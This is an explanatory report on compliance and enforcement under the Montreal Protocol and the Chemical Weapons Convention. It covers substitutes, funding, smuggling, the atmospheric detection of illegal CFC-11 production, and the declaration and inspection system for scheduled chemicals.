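CFCs were themselves substitutes, adopted by manufacturers from 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFC molecules contain only carbon, fluorine and chlorine, and the chlorine destroys ozone. Replacements had to resemble CFCs closely enough to work in similar equipment, so chemists looked for molecules with hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. Replacing one of CFC-12's two chlorine atoms with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does none.

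DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. Environmental groups wanted to ban many of them because they still contained chlorine. The company warned Congress that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs longer. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway in 1990, and the parties to the treaty added them to its controls in 1992. By then DuPont was already selling HFCs. It brought out its first blends in 1991 and was making eight by the end of 1994, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

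HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, the most common HFC, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC emissions rose steeply between 1990 and 2018 in both rich and poor countries, and Lundberg and colleagues found that countries used more HFCs as their limits on HCFCs tightened. The treaty had therefore encouraged the use of harmful chemicals it did not yet control. It still benefited the climate overall because it cut CFCs, which are also strong greenhouse gases.

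The parties agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's administrative office. Manufacturers are turning to HFCs with a weaker warming effect, natural refrigerants, and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of synthetic chemicals.

Each replacement made the previous limit easier to accept, but created an industry with a reason to oppose the next one. The parties could keep the treaty up to date by amending it, though they then had to persuade governments to ratify each amendment.

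### Later deadlines and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s, but their consumption was growing fast, which made leakage to them a serious risk. The treaty gave later deadlines to any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person, and 147 of the 198 parties now have this status. Under the original terms, these countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years and then had ten more years to halve it. Later amendments gave them until 2010 to end their use of CFCs, while industrialised countries had until 1996.

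*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, identifies the ten-year delay as a source of instability, because a country could use those years to build CFC factories and then have more to lose when its own limits began. It also concludes that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments than they got.

Governments agreed on the payments in London in 1990, when they created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries contribute according to the United Nations budget scale, which is based mainly on national income. An executive committee with equal numbers of seats for donors and recipients decides which projects to finance. The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty.

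Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $300,000 of this anyway to replace worn-out machines. The new refrigerant costs an extra $200,000 during the transition, and the new equipment saves $50,000 in electricity. The incremental cost is then $850,000. A grant of this size leaves the factory no worse off for switching, and gives it no profit from having used CFCs.

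Paying more than the extra cost can make the problem worse. Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol gave factories credits for destroying it. Barrett cites an estimate that factories could earn almost twice as much from these credits as from selling refrigerants. This gave them a reason to make more HCFC-22 so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy.

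The fund began with $240 million, and by July 2007 donors had contributed $2.27 billion. It has since approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries.

Barrett warns that fixing one weakness in a treaty's enforcement usually moves the free-rider problem elsewhere. Payments moved it to the rich countries that had to make them. Every donor benefits when a factory in India stops using CFCs, whoever pays for the conversion, so each would prefer that the others pay. The trade ban does not make donors pay, because a donor that fails to pay is still a party. The problem was manageable at first because the sums were small. The entire original fund was little more than 1 per cent of what the EPA expected the United States to spend on its own compliance.

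Donors may find the move away from HFCs harder to finance. Before the parties met in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The gap may reflect free riding among donors, but the fund had also been slow to spend what it had. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, had urged the fund's executive committee to use more of the existing budget.

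### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in soil and stored crops, and they found it harder to replace than refrigerator makers found CFCs. Industrialised countries had to cut their use to 75 per cent of the 1991 level by 1999, 50 per cent by 2001 and 30 per cent by 2003, and to end it in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015 to end theirs. The treaty exempts fumigation for quarantine, and its parties can allow other uses they consider critical.

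Lundberg and colleagues note that the parties often granted exemptions for farming uses of methyl bromide after the deadlines. CFCs also had exemptions for uses that did not yet have a suitable substitute, but the problem lasted longer with methyl bromide. Growers who could not find an affordable alternative had a reason to press their governments for an exemption, and a country that obtained one could keep using the chemical without breaking or leaving the treaty.

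The trade ban has covered methyl bromide since 2000, so poorer substitutes are a natural explanation for the difference. But the ban was also weaker than the one for CFCs, because it applies to the chemical and not to crops grown in treated soil. Countries that relied on farm exports therefore had less to fear from it than refrigerator exporters had from the CFC ban.

### Cheap substitutes or the trade threat

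The case of methyl bromide suggests that the two explanations of the treaty's success apply to different decisions. The threat of losing trade gives a government a reason to join the treaty and stay in it, but does not stop it from negotiating exemptions. The government decides how much restraint to accept based largely on what the substitutes cost.

For CFCs, the two explanations are hard to separate. Dugoua's patent counts contradict the simplest version of the first, in which industry already had the substitutes ready and the treaty did not prompt their development. But the counts do not show that the treaty would have produced the same innovation without a trade ban. Firms invested because they expected the limits to bind their competitors too, and Dugoua thinks the trade measures helped convince them of this.

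HFCs offer a better test, because members began limiting them in 2019 and the trade ban starts only in 2033. Almost all parties have met their first targets, which suggests that substitutes and payments can support the early cuts without a ban in force. But the early cuts are the easiest, and governments already know when the ban will begin. A comparison with the countries that have not ratified the HFC amendment would be more informative. If their HFC use before 2033 falls as fast as it does in similar member countries, cheap substitutes are probably the main reason. If it keeps growing until they ratify just before the deadline, the trade threat matters more.

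## Finding and correcting cheating inside the ozone treaty

The trade ban and the payments gave governments reasons to join the Montreal Protocol and accept its limits. The treaty relies mainly on members' own reports to show whether they keep to those limits. This has worked fairly well with governments that admit they will miss a target, but badly against firms that make or trade the chemicals in secret. In the most serious case, scientists measuring the air found the violation before any government reported it.

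### The non-compliance procedure

Each party must report every year how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty's Secretariat calculates consumption from these figures and compares it with the party's limit. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure for handling noncompliance. A party can accuse another if it supplies evidence, the Secretariat can refer a problem it notices in the data, and a party that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report itself. These cases go to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that normally meets twice a year. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

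The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives three possible responses. The mildest is help, such as money, training or technology. The next is a formal caution, and the last is suspension of rights and privileges under the treaty, including those on trade and funding. A suspended party could end up in much the same position as a non-party.

Some governments, led by Norway, wanted a tougher system. Victor (1996) explains why they did not get it in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade ban without knowing how they would comply, so they distrusted strict supervision. The United States became less keen on a tougher system because it did not want a committee that could rule on its payments to the Multilateral Fund. Patrick Széll, who chaired the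 group that drafted the procedure, concluded that the stricter a treaty's obligations are, the weaker its supervision tends to be.

The committee spent its first years chasing missing reports. In 1993 it summoned nine countries that had not supplied baseline data, the figures used to calculate their limits under the treaty. Six came, and five of the nine handed over their data at the meeting or shortly before it. Mauritania still had not done so in 1995, when the committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing country under the treaty, which would also have ended its access to the fund. Mauritania supplied the figures within days. But that threat applied only to baseline data, and in the same year about half of all parties had still not reported their annual data for 1993. The committee also looked only for missing figures. Victor found that neither the Secretariat nor any party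 had ever formally questioned the accuracy of a reported figure.

### Russia reports itself

Industrialised countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996. In 1995 Russia announced that it, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine would miss this deadline, and asked for five more years. Russia wanted the full meeting of the parties to decide, but the request went to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as an admission of non-compliance and considered each country separately. The five admitted only to a future breach, and the data they reported showed that they had complied so far. Many observers privately doubted the Russian figures, which nobody could check independently.

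Poland and Bulgaria still had a chance of meeting the deadline. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had to submit plans for returning to compliance. None of the three counted as a developing country, so they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, offered to pay, but only after the committee had approved each plan. Russia had ignored repeated requests for baseline data, but supplied them once approval depended on it. *Decision VII/18*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, also made later payments depend on Russia settling any open questions with the committee. It let Russia keep exporting to other former Soviet states if Russia prevented re-exports to the rest of the treaty's members. Russia objected strongly to the trade limits, but the other parties adopted the decision "by consensus".

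In 1996 Russia consumed 13,955 tonnes, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, of chemicals it should have given up. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* records that the parties combined all three levels of the list in 1998. Russia would keep receiving aid and count as a member in good standing as long as it kept to its own schedule for ending production by 1 June 2000. The parties also cautioned Russia that if it failed, they would consider suspension, and possibly measures to cut off trade in the chemicals.

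A month earlier, ten donor countries had pledged $19 million to close the Russian factories, on top of $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The factories had about half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* notes that Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, and closed CFC production on 20 December 2000. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reported that the firms got their money only after the donors had confirmation of the closure, and that the World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years.

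Russia therefore stopped almost five years late, and the parties never carried out their threat. Donors' money cannot explain the whole decline, because Russian consumption of CFCs fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, before donors offered to pay for closing factories. But paying after the factories closed avoided the risk that firms would take the money and keep producing.

### Smuggling and the price gap

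Some of the Russian output reached the United States illegally. Recycled chemicals did not count towards the treaty's limits. According to EIA's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), European brokers in the mid-1990s passed off new Russian CFCs as recycled and shipped them towards Latin America or the Caribbean, and traders diverted them to the American market on the way.

The trade was profitable because the treaty had split the world market in two. Rich countries stopped making CFCs while millions of their refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed refills. Developing countries could go on producing under the later deadlines that had persuaded them to join, which gave smugglers a supply. CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, cost about $2 a kilogram in China when it sold for $35 in the European Union, so a smuggler could make up to $330,000 on ten tonnes, less the cost of transport and bribes.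 A tighter limit raises the price only in the restricted market, so smuggling becomes more attractive until users have replaced their equipment and demand disappears.

Estimates of how much was smuggled vary widely. American authorities thought smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 between 1994 and 1995. An industry account, *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, cites an estimate of up to 38,000 tons a year worldwide, or a fifth of legal trade. Customs officers caught little of it. Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down CFC smuggling* reported that American officials had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in total, while an estimated 20 million pounds had crossed the border in the previous year alone.

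The German company Taifun sold Chinese CFCs and halons as recycled stock from the German military. A Belgian customer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The chemicals were too pure to have come from old equipment.

From 1998 to mid-2003, American prosecutors won convictions or guilty pleas from 119 defendants, and courts imposed $40 million in fines and 76 years in prison. EIA credits these cases with deterring others, although demand must also have fallen as owners scrapped old equipment. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, and since 2006 officials in the importing and exporting countries have been able to check with each other that both have licensed a shipment. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) estimates that these checks have prevented at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade over the past decade.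 The checks are voluntary, and most trade still happens without them.

The pattern returned with HFCs, whose supply the European Union began to cut in 2015. By 2018 prices had reached six to thirteen times their earlier level. Reported seizures in Europe rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 in 2024, according to Refindustry, a trade publication. This may reflect more smuggling, better policing or both. The European industry estimated in 2022 that illegal HFCs could make up to 30 per cent of the market, but legal producers have an interest in a high figure. The Union's quota will fall by nearly half in 2027, which will probably widen the price gap again.

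Penalties in Europe have often been too low to deter smugglers. In 2020 a representative of one HFC producer said a single shipment could bring a profit of €200,000 and a fine of as little as €5,000. Even a smuggler who was certain to be caught could still profit after paying such a fine, unless officials also seized the cargo.

The treaty's own records are a poor guide to illegal trade. Parties reported seizures of about 1,781 tonnes between 2002 and early 2023, while the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) counted 5,866 tonnes from public sources over the same period.

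### How scientists found the CFC-11 violation

A government's reports can leave out production that it doesn't know about or wants to hide. But CFCs end up in the air, which scientists in any country can sample. Production of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, was due to end worldwide by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still released some CFC-11, but those emissions should have kept falling.

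*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast as before. Scientists can calculate emissions from the rate of decline because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and loses 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released 60,000. If it falls by 25,000 the next year, emissions have risen to about 75,000.

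The method is sensitive to the rate of destruction. In this example, a rate of 1.8 per cent instead of 2 would lower the estimated emissions by 10,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had actually risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, but warned that changes in the upper atmosphere could account for as much as half of that rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

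To find the source, Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from two islands, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings there jump when polluted air passes over. A computer model uses weather records to trace the air back over the places it crossed in the preceding days, and calculates how much a source in each place would raise the reading. For example, 1,000 tonnes a year from a province might add 2 units when the wind blows from there. If the station then records 14 units above the background, the province's emissions are about 7,000 tonnes a year. Many patterns of emissions could explain a single reading, so the researchers look for the map of emissions that best fits thousands of readings under different winds.

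Researchers found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by 7,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the source of the rest, because few stations take frequent measurements near other likely sources.

Air measurements cannot identify individual factories, so investigators from EIA approached foam companies in China. Eighteen of the 21 they interviewed, across ten provinces, confirmed that they mainly used CFC-11 to make foam. The *New York Times* reached similar conclusions. Environmental officials in Shandong had warned in a 2016 report that the foam industry was using large amounts of illegally produced CFC-11, two years before the rest of the world learned of it.

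China responded with a nationwide enforcement campaign, and emissions fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) reported the fall worldwide, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) reported it in that region.

| Area and period | Change in yearly emissions (tonnes) | Study |
|---|---|---|
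| World, after 2012 | +13,000 ± 5,000 | Montzka and colleagues (2018) |
| Eastern China, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | +7,000 ± 3,000 | Rigby and colleagues |
| Eastern China, 2014–2017 to 2019 | −10,000 ± 3,000 | Park and colleagues |
| World, 2018 to 2019 | −18,000 ± 6,000 | Montzka and colleagues (2021) |

Park and colleagues also found that regional emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that factories had stopped making CFC-11, and that foam makers had not merely switched to storing it.

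The rise went undetected for more than five years, and much of the damage is permanent. EIA's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* estimates the illegal emissions from 2012 to 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. More of the gas remains trapped in foam and will leak out for decades. Montzka and colleagues put this extra stock at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The range is so wide because stations measure emissions rather than production.

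### Feedstocks and monitoring gaps in 2026

CFC-11 was an unusually clear case because almost nobody had a legal reason to make it. Illegal production of other controlled chemicals is harder to identify, because the treaty does not limit production for use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The world produced nearly a million tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2019, and more than 70 per cent of it was feedstock, mainly for plastics such as PTFE and for newer refrigerants. Some of this feedstock leaks, and EIA worries that traders could divert some to the black market.

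*Global increase of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons from 2010 to 2020* (Western et al., 2023) found rising emissions of five less common CFCs. Three probably escape from factories that make HFCs and other chemicals, which the treaty allows. The other two have no known current use. A station downwind might locate such emissions, but its measurements alone would not show whether anyone had broken a rule.

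These leaks have become significant. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that feedstock chemicals are leaking in larger amounts than scientists expected. Research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

After the CFC-11 case, the parties adopted decisions on finding and filling gaps in the network of monitoring stations. But in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Countries can also free ride on monitoring, because they can use the results without helping to pay for the stations.

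### Whether correction deters the next violator

The procedure has stayed lenient. In 2009 Russia breached the trade ban by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not ratified the relevant amendments. The parties decided that no further action was necessary because Russia had since tightened its rules, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*. The decisions that EIA lists as the parties' response to CFC-11 concern monitoring, illegal trade and the treaty's institutions, and none is a finding against China. Scientists had located much of the source, but the treaty's bodies did not officially attribute it.

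Leniency makes governments more willing to admit a problem, because they expect help. In 2025, for example, Israel reported that it had exceeded its HCFC limit the year before. Harsher penalties might have led Russia to hide its breach in 1995, when nobody could check its figures. In the deterrence condition, raising the penalty (F) can lower the chance of detection (p) if most detection depends on confession.

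Rewarding violators could encourage others, but the payment to Russia was too small for any government to build CFC factories in the hope of getting one like it. The $29 million for closing the factories comes to roughly $1,700 for each tonne of CFCs that Russia made in 1996, less than the price of a tonne in China at the time.

Victor points out that the number of cases is a poor measure of deterrence, because a procedure that nobody uses may be useless or may frighten everyone into complying. The Mauritanian case suggests that threatening to withhold aid works, but the threat has no force against a country that receives none. Such a country risks embarrassment and a suspension that the parties have been reluctant to impose. Those risks may be enough for CFCs, since substitutes have left a national economy little to gain from cheating.

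Firms can still gain a lot by cheating, and their own governments do punish them. American prosecutors jailed smugglers, and the Chinese state could close illegal factories once it chose to. The treaty therefore depends on governments being willing to enforce its limits at home, and on evidence that makes it awkward for them not to. If a firm in Shandong started making CFC-11 again, measurements from Jeju would probably reveal the emissions, but a firm in a region with no station downwind could operate for years before anyone traced the emissions to it.

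## Declarations, inspections and trade limits under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The ozone treaty does not limit the chemicals that factories use as feedstock, which makes it hard to tell legal production from illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this problem throughout the chemical industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also raw materials for inks, plastics and pesticides. Governments therefore banned turning these ingredients into weapons rather than banning them outright, and agreed to report what their factories do with them and to let inspectors check.

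### How the Convention defines a weapon

The Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. A laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but 5 tonnes would be far more than that purpose requires. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that this definition also covers chemicals that nobody has yet discovered. Trapp, a chemist, advised on the negotiations and then spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

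Inspectors cannot track every toxic chemical, so the Convention lists the ones that matter most in three schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria for each schedule.

| Schedule | Criteria | Example | Peaceful use of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no peaceful use; mainly developed or used as a weapon | Sarin, a nerve agent | Testing protective equipment |
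| 2 | Can serve to make weapons; some legitimate uses; not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Solvent for inks and dyes |
| 3 | Can serve to make weapons; made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Making plastics |

A country may hold at most 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also report and accept inspections, because some could switch to making ingredients for weapons.

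The schedules only determine what factories must report and which factories inspectors visit. They do not define a chemical weapon, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Parliament of Canada. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules. EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that a government can still wage chemical warfare with chlorine after inspectors have overseen the destruction of its sarin and mustard gas, as the Syrian civil war showed. Such an attack is illegal because the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose, but routine inspections can do little to prevent it.

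### Following thiodiglycol through the system

Thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical reaction. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a site that produces, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne of it a year to declare this, and a site that handles more than 10 tonnes to accept routine inspections as well. A factory that uses 12 tonnes a year to make ink must therefore do both. The thresholds are lower for the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, down to 1 kilogram for a declaration and 10 kilograms for inspections.

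The factory reports to its own government, which declares the factory's plans to the OPCW at least 60 days before each calendar year begins and the actual quantities within 90 days after it ends. The declaration gives the factory's address and capacity, the amounts it made, used, imported and exported, and what it used them for. The government also reports national totals, including the amounts traded with each country.

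Inspectors first visit within a year of the first declaration. They assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily it could switch to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return, up to twice a year. It gives at least 48 hours' notice of each visit, which can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors have to confirm that the declared quantities are right, that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to make weapons, and that the site contains no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which here would mean mustard gas. They can examine storage tanks, pipes, reactors and waste, read the factory's records and take samples.

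Inspectors can check the records with simple arithmetic. If the factory began the year with 2 tonnes of the chemical, bought 12 and has 1 left, it must account for the other 13. If each tonne of ink takes 50 kilograms and the factory made 240 tonnes of ink, 12 tonnes went into the product and 1 is missing. The missing tonne may have gone into waste or spoiled batches, so the inspectors ask for an explanation. Trapp notes that chemistry rarely allows the strict accounting that inspectors apply to nuclear material. For industry, the system relies more on risk assessment and spot checks.

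The thresholds leave some gaps. A factory that uses 9 tonnes a year must declare itself but gets no routine inspections, and a government could spread 9 tonnes over ten sites so that none had to declare anything. Weak mixtures are also generally exempt. Any of this would still be illegal if the purpose were to make weapons, but routine checks would be unlikely to reveal it.

If the factory exports thiodiglycol to another member, both governments report the shipment, and a difference between their figures may point to diversion. The figures have often differed because governments understood "import" and "export" differently. According to the WTO, members agreed on common definitions in 2008 to reduce these discrepancies. The factory is not allowed to sell thiodiglycol to a non-member.

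### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical firms worry that inspectors will learn their recipes and production methods. The Convention therefore directs inspectors to the plant that handles the listed chemical, and the OPCW usually agrees with the government on detailed procedures for each site. Other members can obtain a list of declared sites with their addresses, main activities and chemicals, but it omits each plant's capacity and output.

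If inspectors ask to see parts of the site that the agreement does not cover, the government can use "managed access". Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter. The government can also limit sample tests to listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn what else a product contains.

In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) reports what British officials learned from trial inspections of government sites that held military secrets. The officials concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access, provided staff prepared it carefully. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful.

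### Inspectors, sites and stockpiles

Of the four states outside the Convention, Israel has signed it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not. The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and August 2025. Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) reported the 3,000th in August 2015, so the average since then has been about 190 a year. The organisation has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

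The Indian research institute IDSA (2013) put the number of declared industrial sites at 5,382. At 190 visits a year, inspectors would need about 28 years to visit each site once. By June 2014 they had visited just over 2,000, according to the American Chemical Society. Sites that handle large amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals are more likely to be visited than the average declared site, because the OPCW inspects risky sites more often and some declared sites fall below the thresholds for inspection.

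Because inspectors routinely visit declared sites, a government that wanted chemical weapons would probably build a secret plant to make them. That costs more than using a declared site, and foreign intelligence services may notice the plant.

Declared stockpiles are easier to verify because inspectors can count the munitions and watch their destruction. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Members also declared 97 former production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

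Some of this destruction took place after the final deadline of April 2012, which both the United States and Russia missed. The other parties let them finish late, on condition that they set a completion date, reported regularly and received visits from the OPCW's Executive Council. Trapp considers this better than amending the treaty, because an amendment would have made the delay look normal. The ozone treaty's parties had handled Russia's late phase-out of CFCs similarly.

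The total covers only what governments declared. The OPCW never managed to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

### Challenge inspections

The Convention's way to search for undeclared weapons is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member country, declared or not, and that country cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. FDD (2021), an American think tank, points out that the OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection on its own suspicion.

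No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, although governments have often accused each other of violations. Tucker notes that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested one.

Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for a government. The request may expose the spies or intercepted messages behind the accusation, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. The accused government could present such a result as proof of its innocence. Trapp believes members avoided challenge inspections in Syria because of the political risks and because a failed inspection could have discredited the procedure. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write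 that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful protector.

The council's power to block an inspection does not seem to be the main obstacle to members requesting one. In 2013 the council instructed inspectors to visit any site in Syria that a member linked to the country's weapons programme, and gave itself no power to stop these visits, though the OPCW's director-general could still decline an unwarranted request. No member used this right to name sites either.

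The state that requests an inspection bears these risks alone, while all members benefit if inspectors expose a violator. Each state would therefore prefer that another make the request, which creates a free-rider problem in enforcement itself. For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no state has to make an accusation.

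A large challenge inspection would also strain the OPCW. Tucker's workshop planned one for a fictional 700-acre industrial complex and assumed it would take 30 inspectors, nearly a third of the number the OPCW has now. The OPCW would have had to cut routine inspections to pay for it.

Challenge inspections may deter violators even though no member has requested one. But some officials already feared in 2002 that the threat of an inspection would lose credibility unless a member requested one soon.

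### What non-parties lose in trade

Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and since 29 April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. In the three years before that, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party if its government provided a certificate that named the final user and stated that the chemicals would be used peacefully and not resold. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties with such a certificate.

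The bans therefore apply to the chemicals that are traded least. Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any commercial market, and by definition industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large quantities. Suppose factories in a non-party buy 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at $10 a kilogram. The ban cuts off $500,000 in supplies, and the factories also lose whatever they would have earned from them, unless they find another solvent or make their own. A government that regards chemical weapons as part of its defence is unlikely to give them up to avoid that loss.

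Unlike the ozone treaty, the Convention does not extend its trade bans to products, so a non-party can still export goods it made with Schedule 2 chemicals. Egypt and Israel have stayed outside the Convention even though the Schedule 2 ban has been in force for more than 25 years. The ban is probably more useful for keeping precursors away from governments that might turn them into weapons than for getting states to join. Members also receive training and support for peaceful chemistry, and help if someone attacks them with chemical weapons, but these benefits too are modest compared with a serious security concern.

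### Why most states gave up chemical weapons

Since the trade limits are weak, other reasons must explain why nearly every state joined. One is that chemical weapons are of little use to a modern army. Gas does less harm to troops with masks and protective suits, and a change of wind can blow it back on the attackers. History partly supports this. Italy used gas against Abyssinia in the 1930s, and Japan used it against China in the Second World War, but nobody used it in the fighting in Europe, according to the National Defense University. Abyssinian and Chinese troops had less protection and less ability to retaliate than the main European armies.

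Yet the United States and the Soviet Union built larger and more advanced chemical arsenals during the Cold War, which they probably would not have done if they had thought the weapons useless. They may have wanted them mainly to deter each other, in which case each could safely disarm if the other did too.

Others credit a moral taboo. The chairman of the Nobel Committee cited this taboo in 2013, when the OPCW won the Peace Prize. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but not their possession. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and some reserved the right to use the weapons against states that had not joined, so the early taboo was mostly against using them first. It did not stop Italy from using them against Abyssinia, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Moral revulsion may explain the restraint in Europe during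 the Second World War, but fear of retaliation explains it equally well.

Verification may be why governments gave up their declared chemical weapons under the Convention but not under the Protocol. The Protocol banned only the use of the weapons and had no inspectors, and major powers kept their stocks. Under the Convention, governments destroyed all the stocks they declared. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because it also bans possession but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under that treaty until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. But the Cold War ended shortly before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, which made disarmament easier with or without inspections. Syria also hid chemical weapons despite inspections.

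All three explanations may be partly right. If the weapons had little military value, governments had little to gain by cheating, and even imperfect inspections could reassure them that their rivals were not keeping large stocks. The same inspections would probably not have been enough for a weapon that could decide a war.

### Revealing enough, but not too much

Stronger inspections would have created a different problem, a security risk for the inspected state. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state will disarm only if it can see that its rival is disarming too, but the access needed to check this may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. A treaty is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is enough to deter cheating and still safe enough for the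 inspected state to accept.

Suppose a state would gain 100 by cheating and lose 400 if inspectors caught it. Inspections deter it if the chance of detection is above 25%. If each building that inspectors enter raises this chance by 6 percentage points, the inspectors need access to five buildings. If each visit also exposes secrets worth 10 to the host, the host loses 50 in total. A state that values the treaty at 80 will still accept the inspections.

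Now suppose the buildings house both civilian and military work, and the two look alike. Each visit then raises the chance of detection by only 2 points, so inspectors need access to 13 buildings, and the host loses 130. The state will refuse, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify it with little loss.

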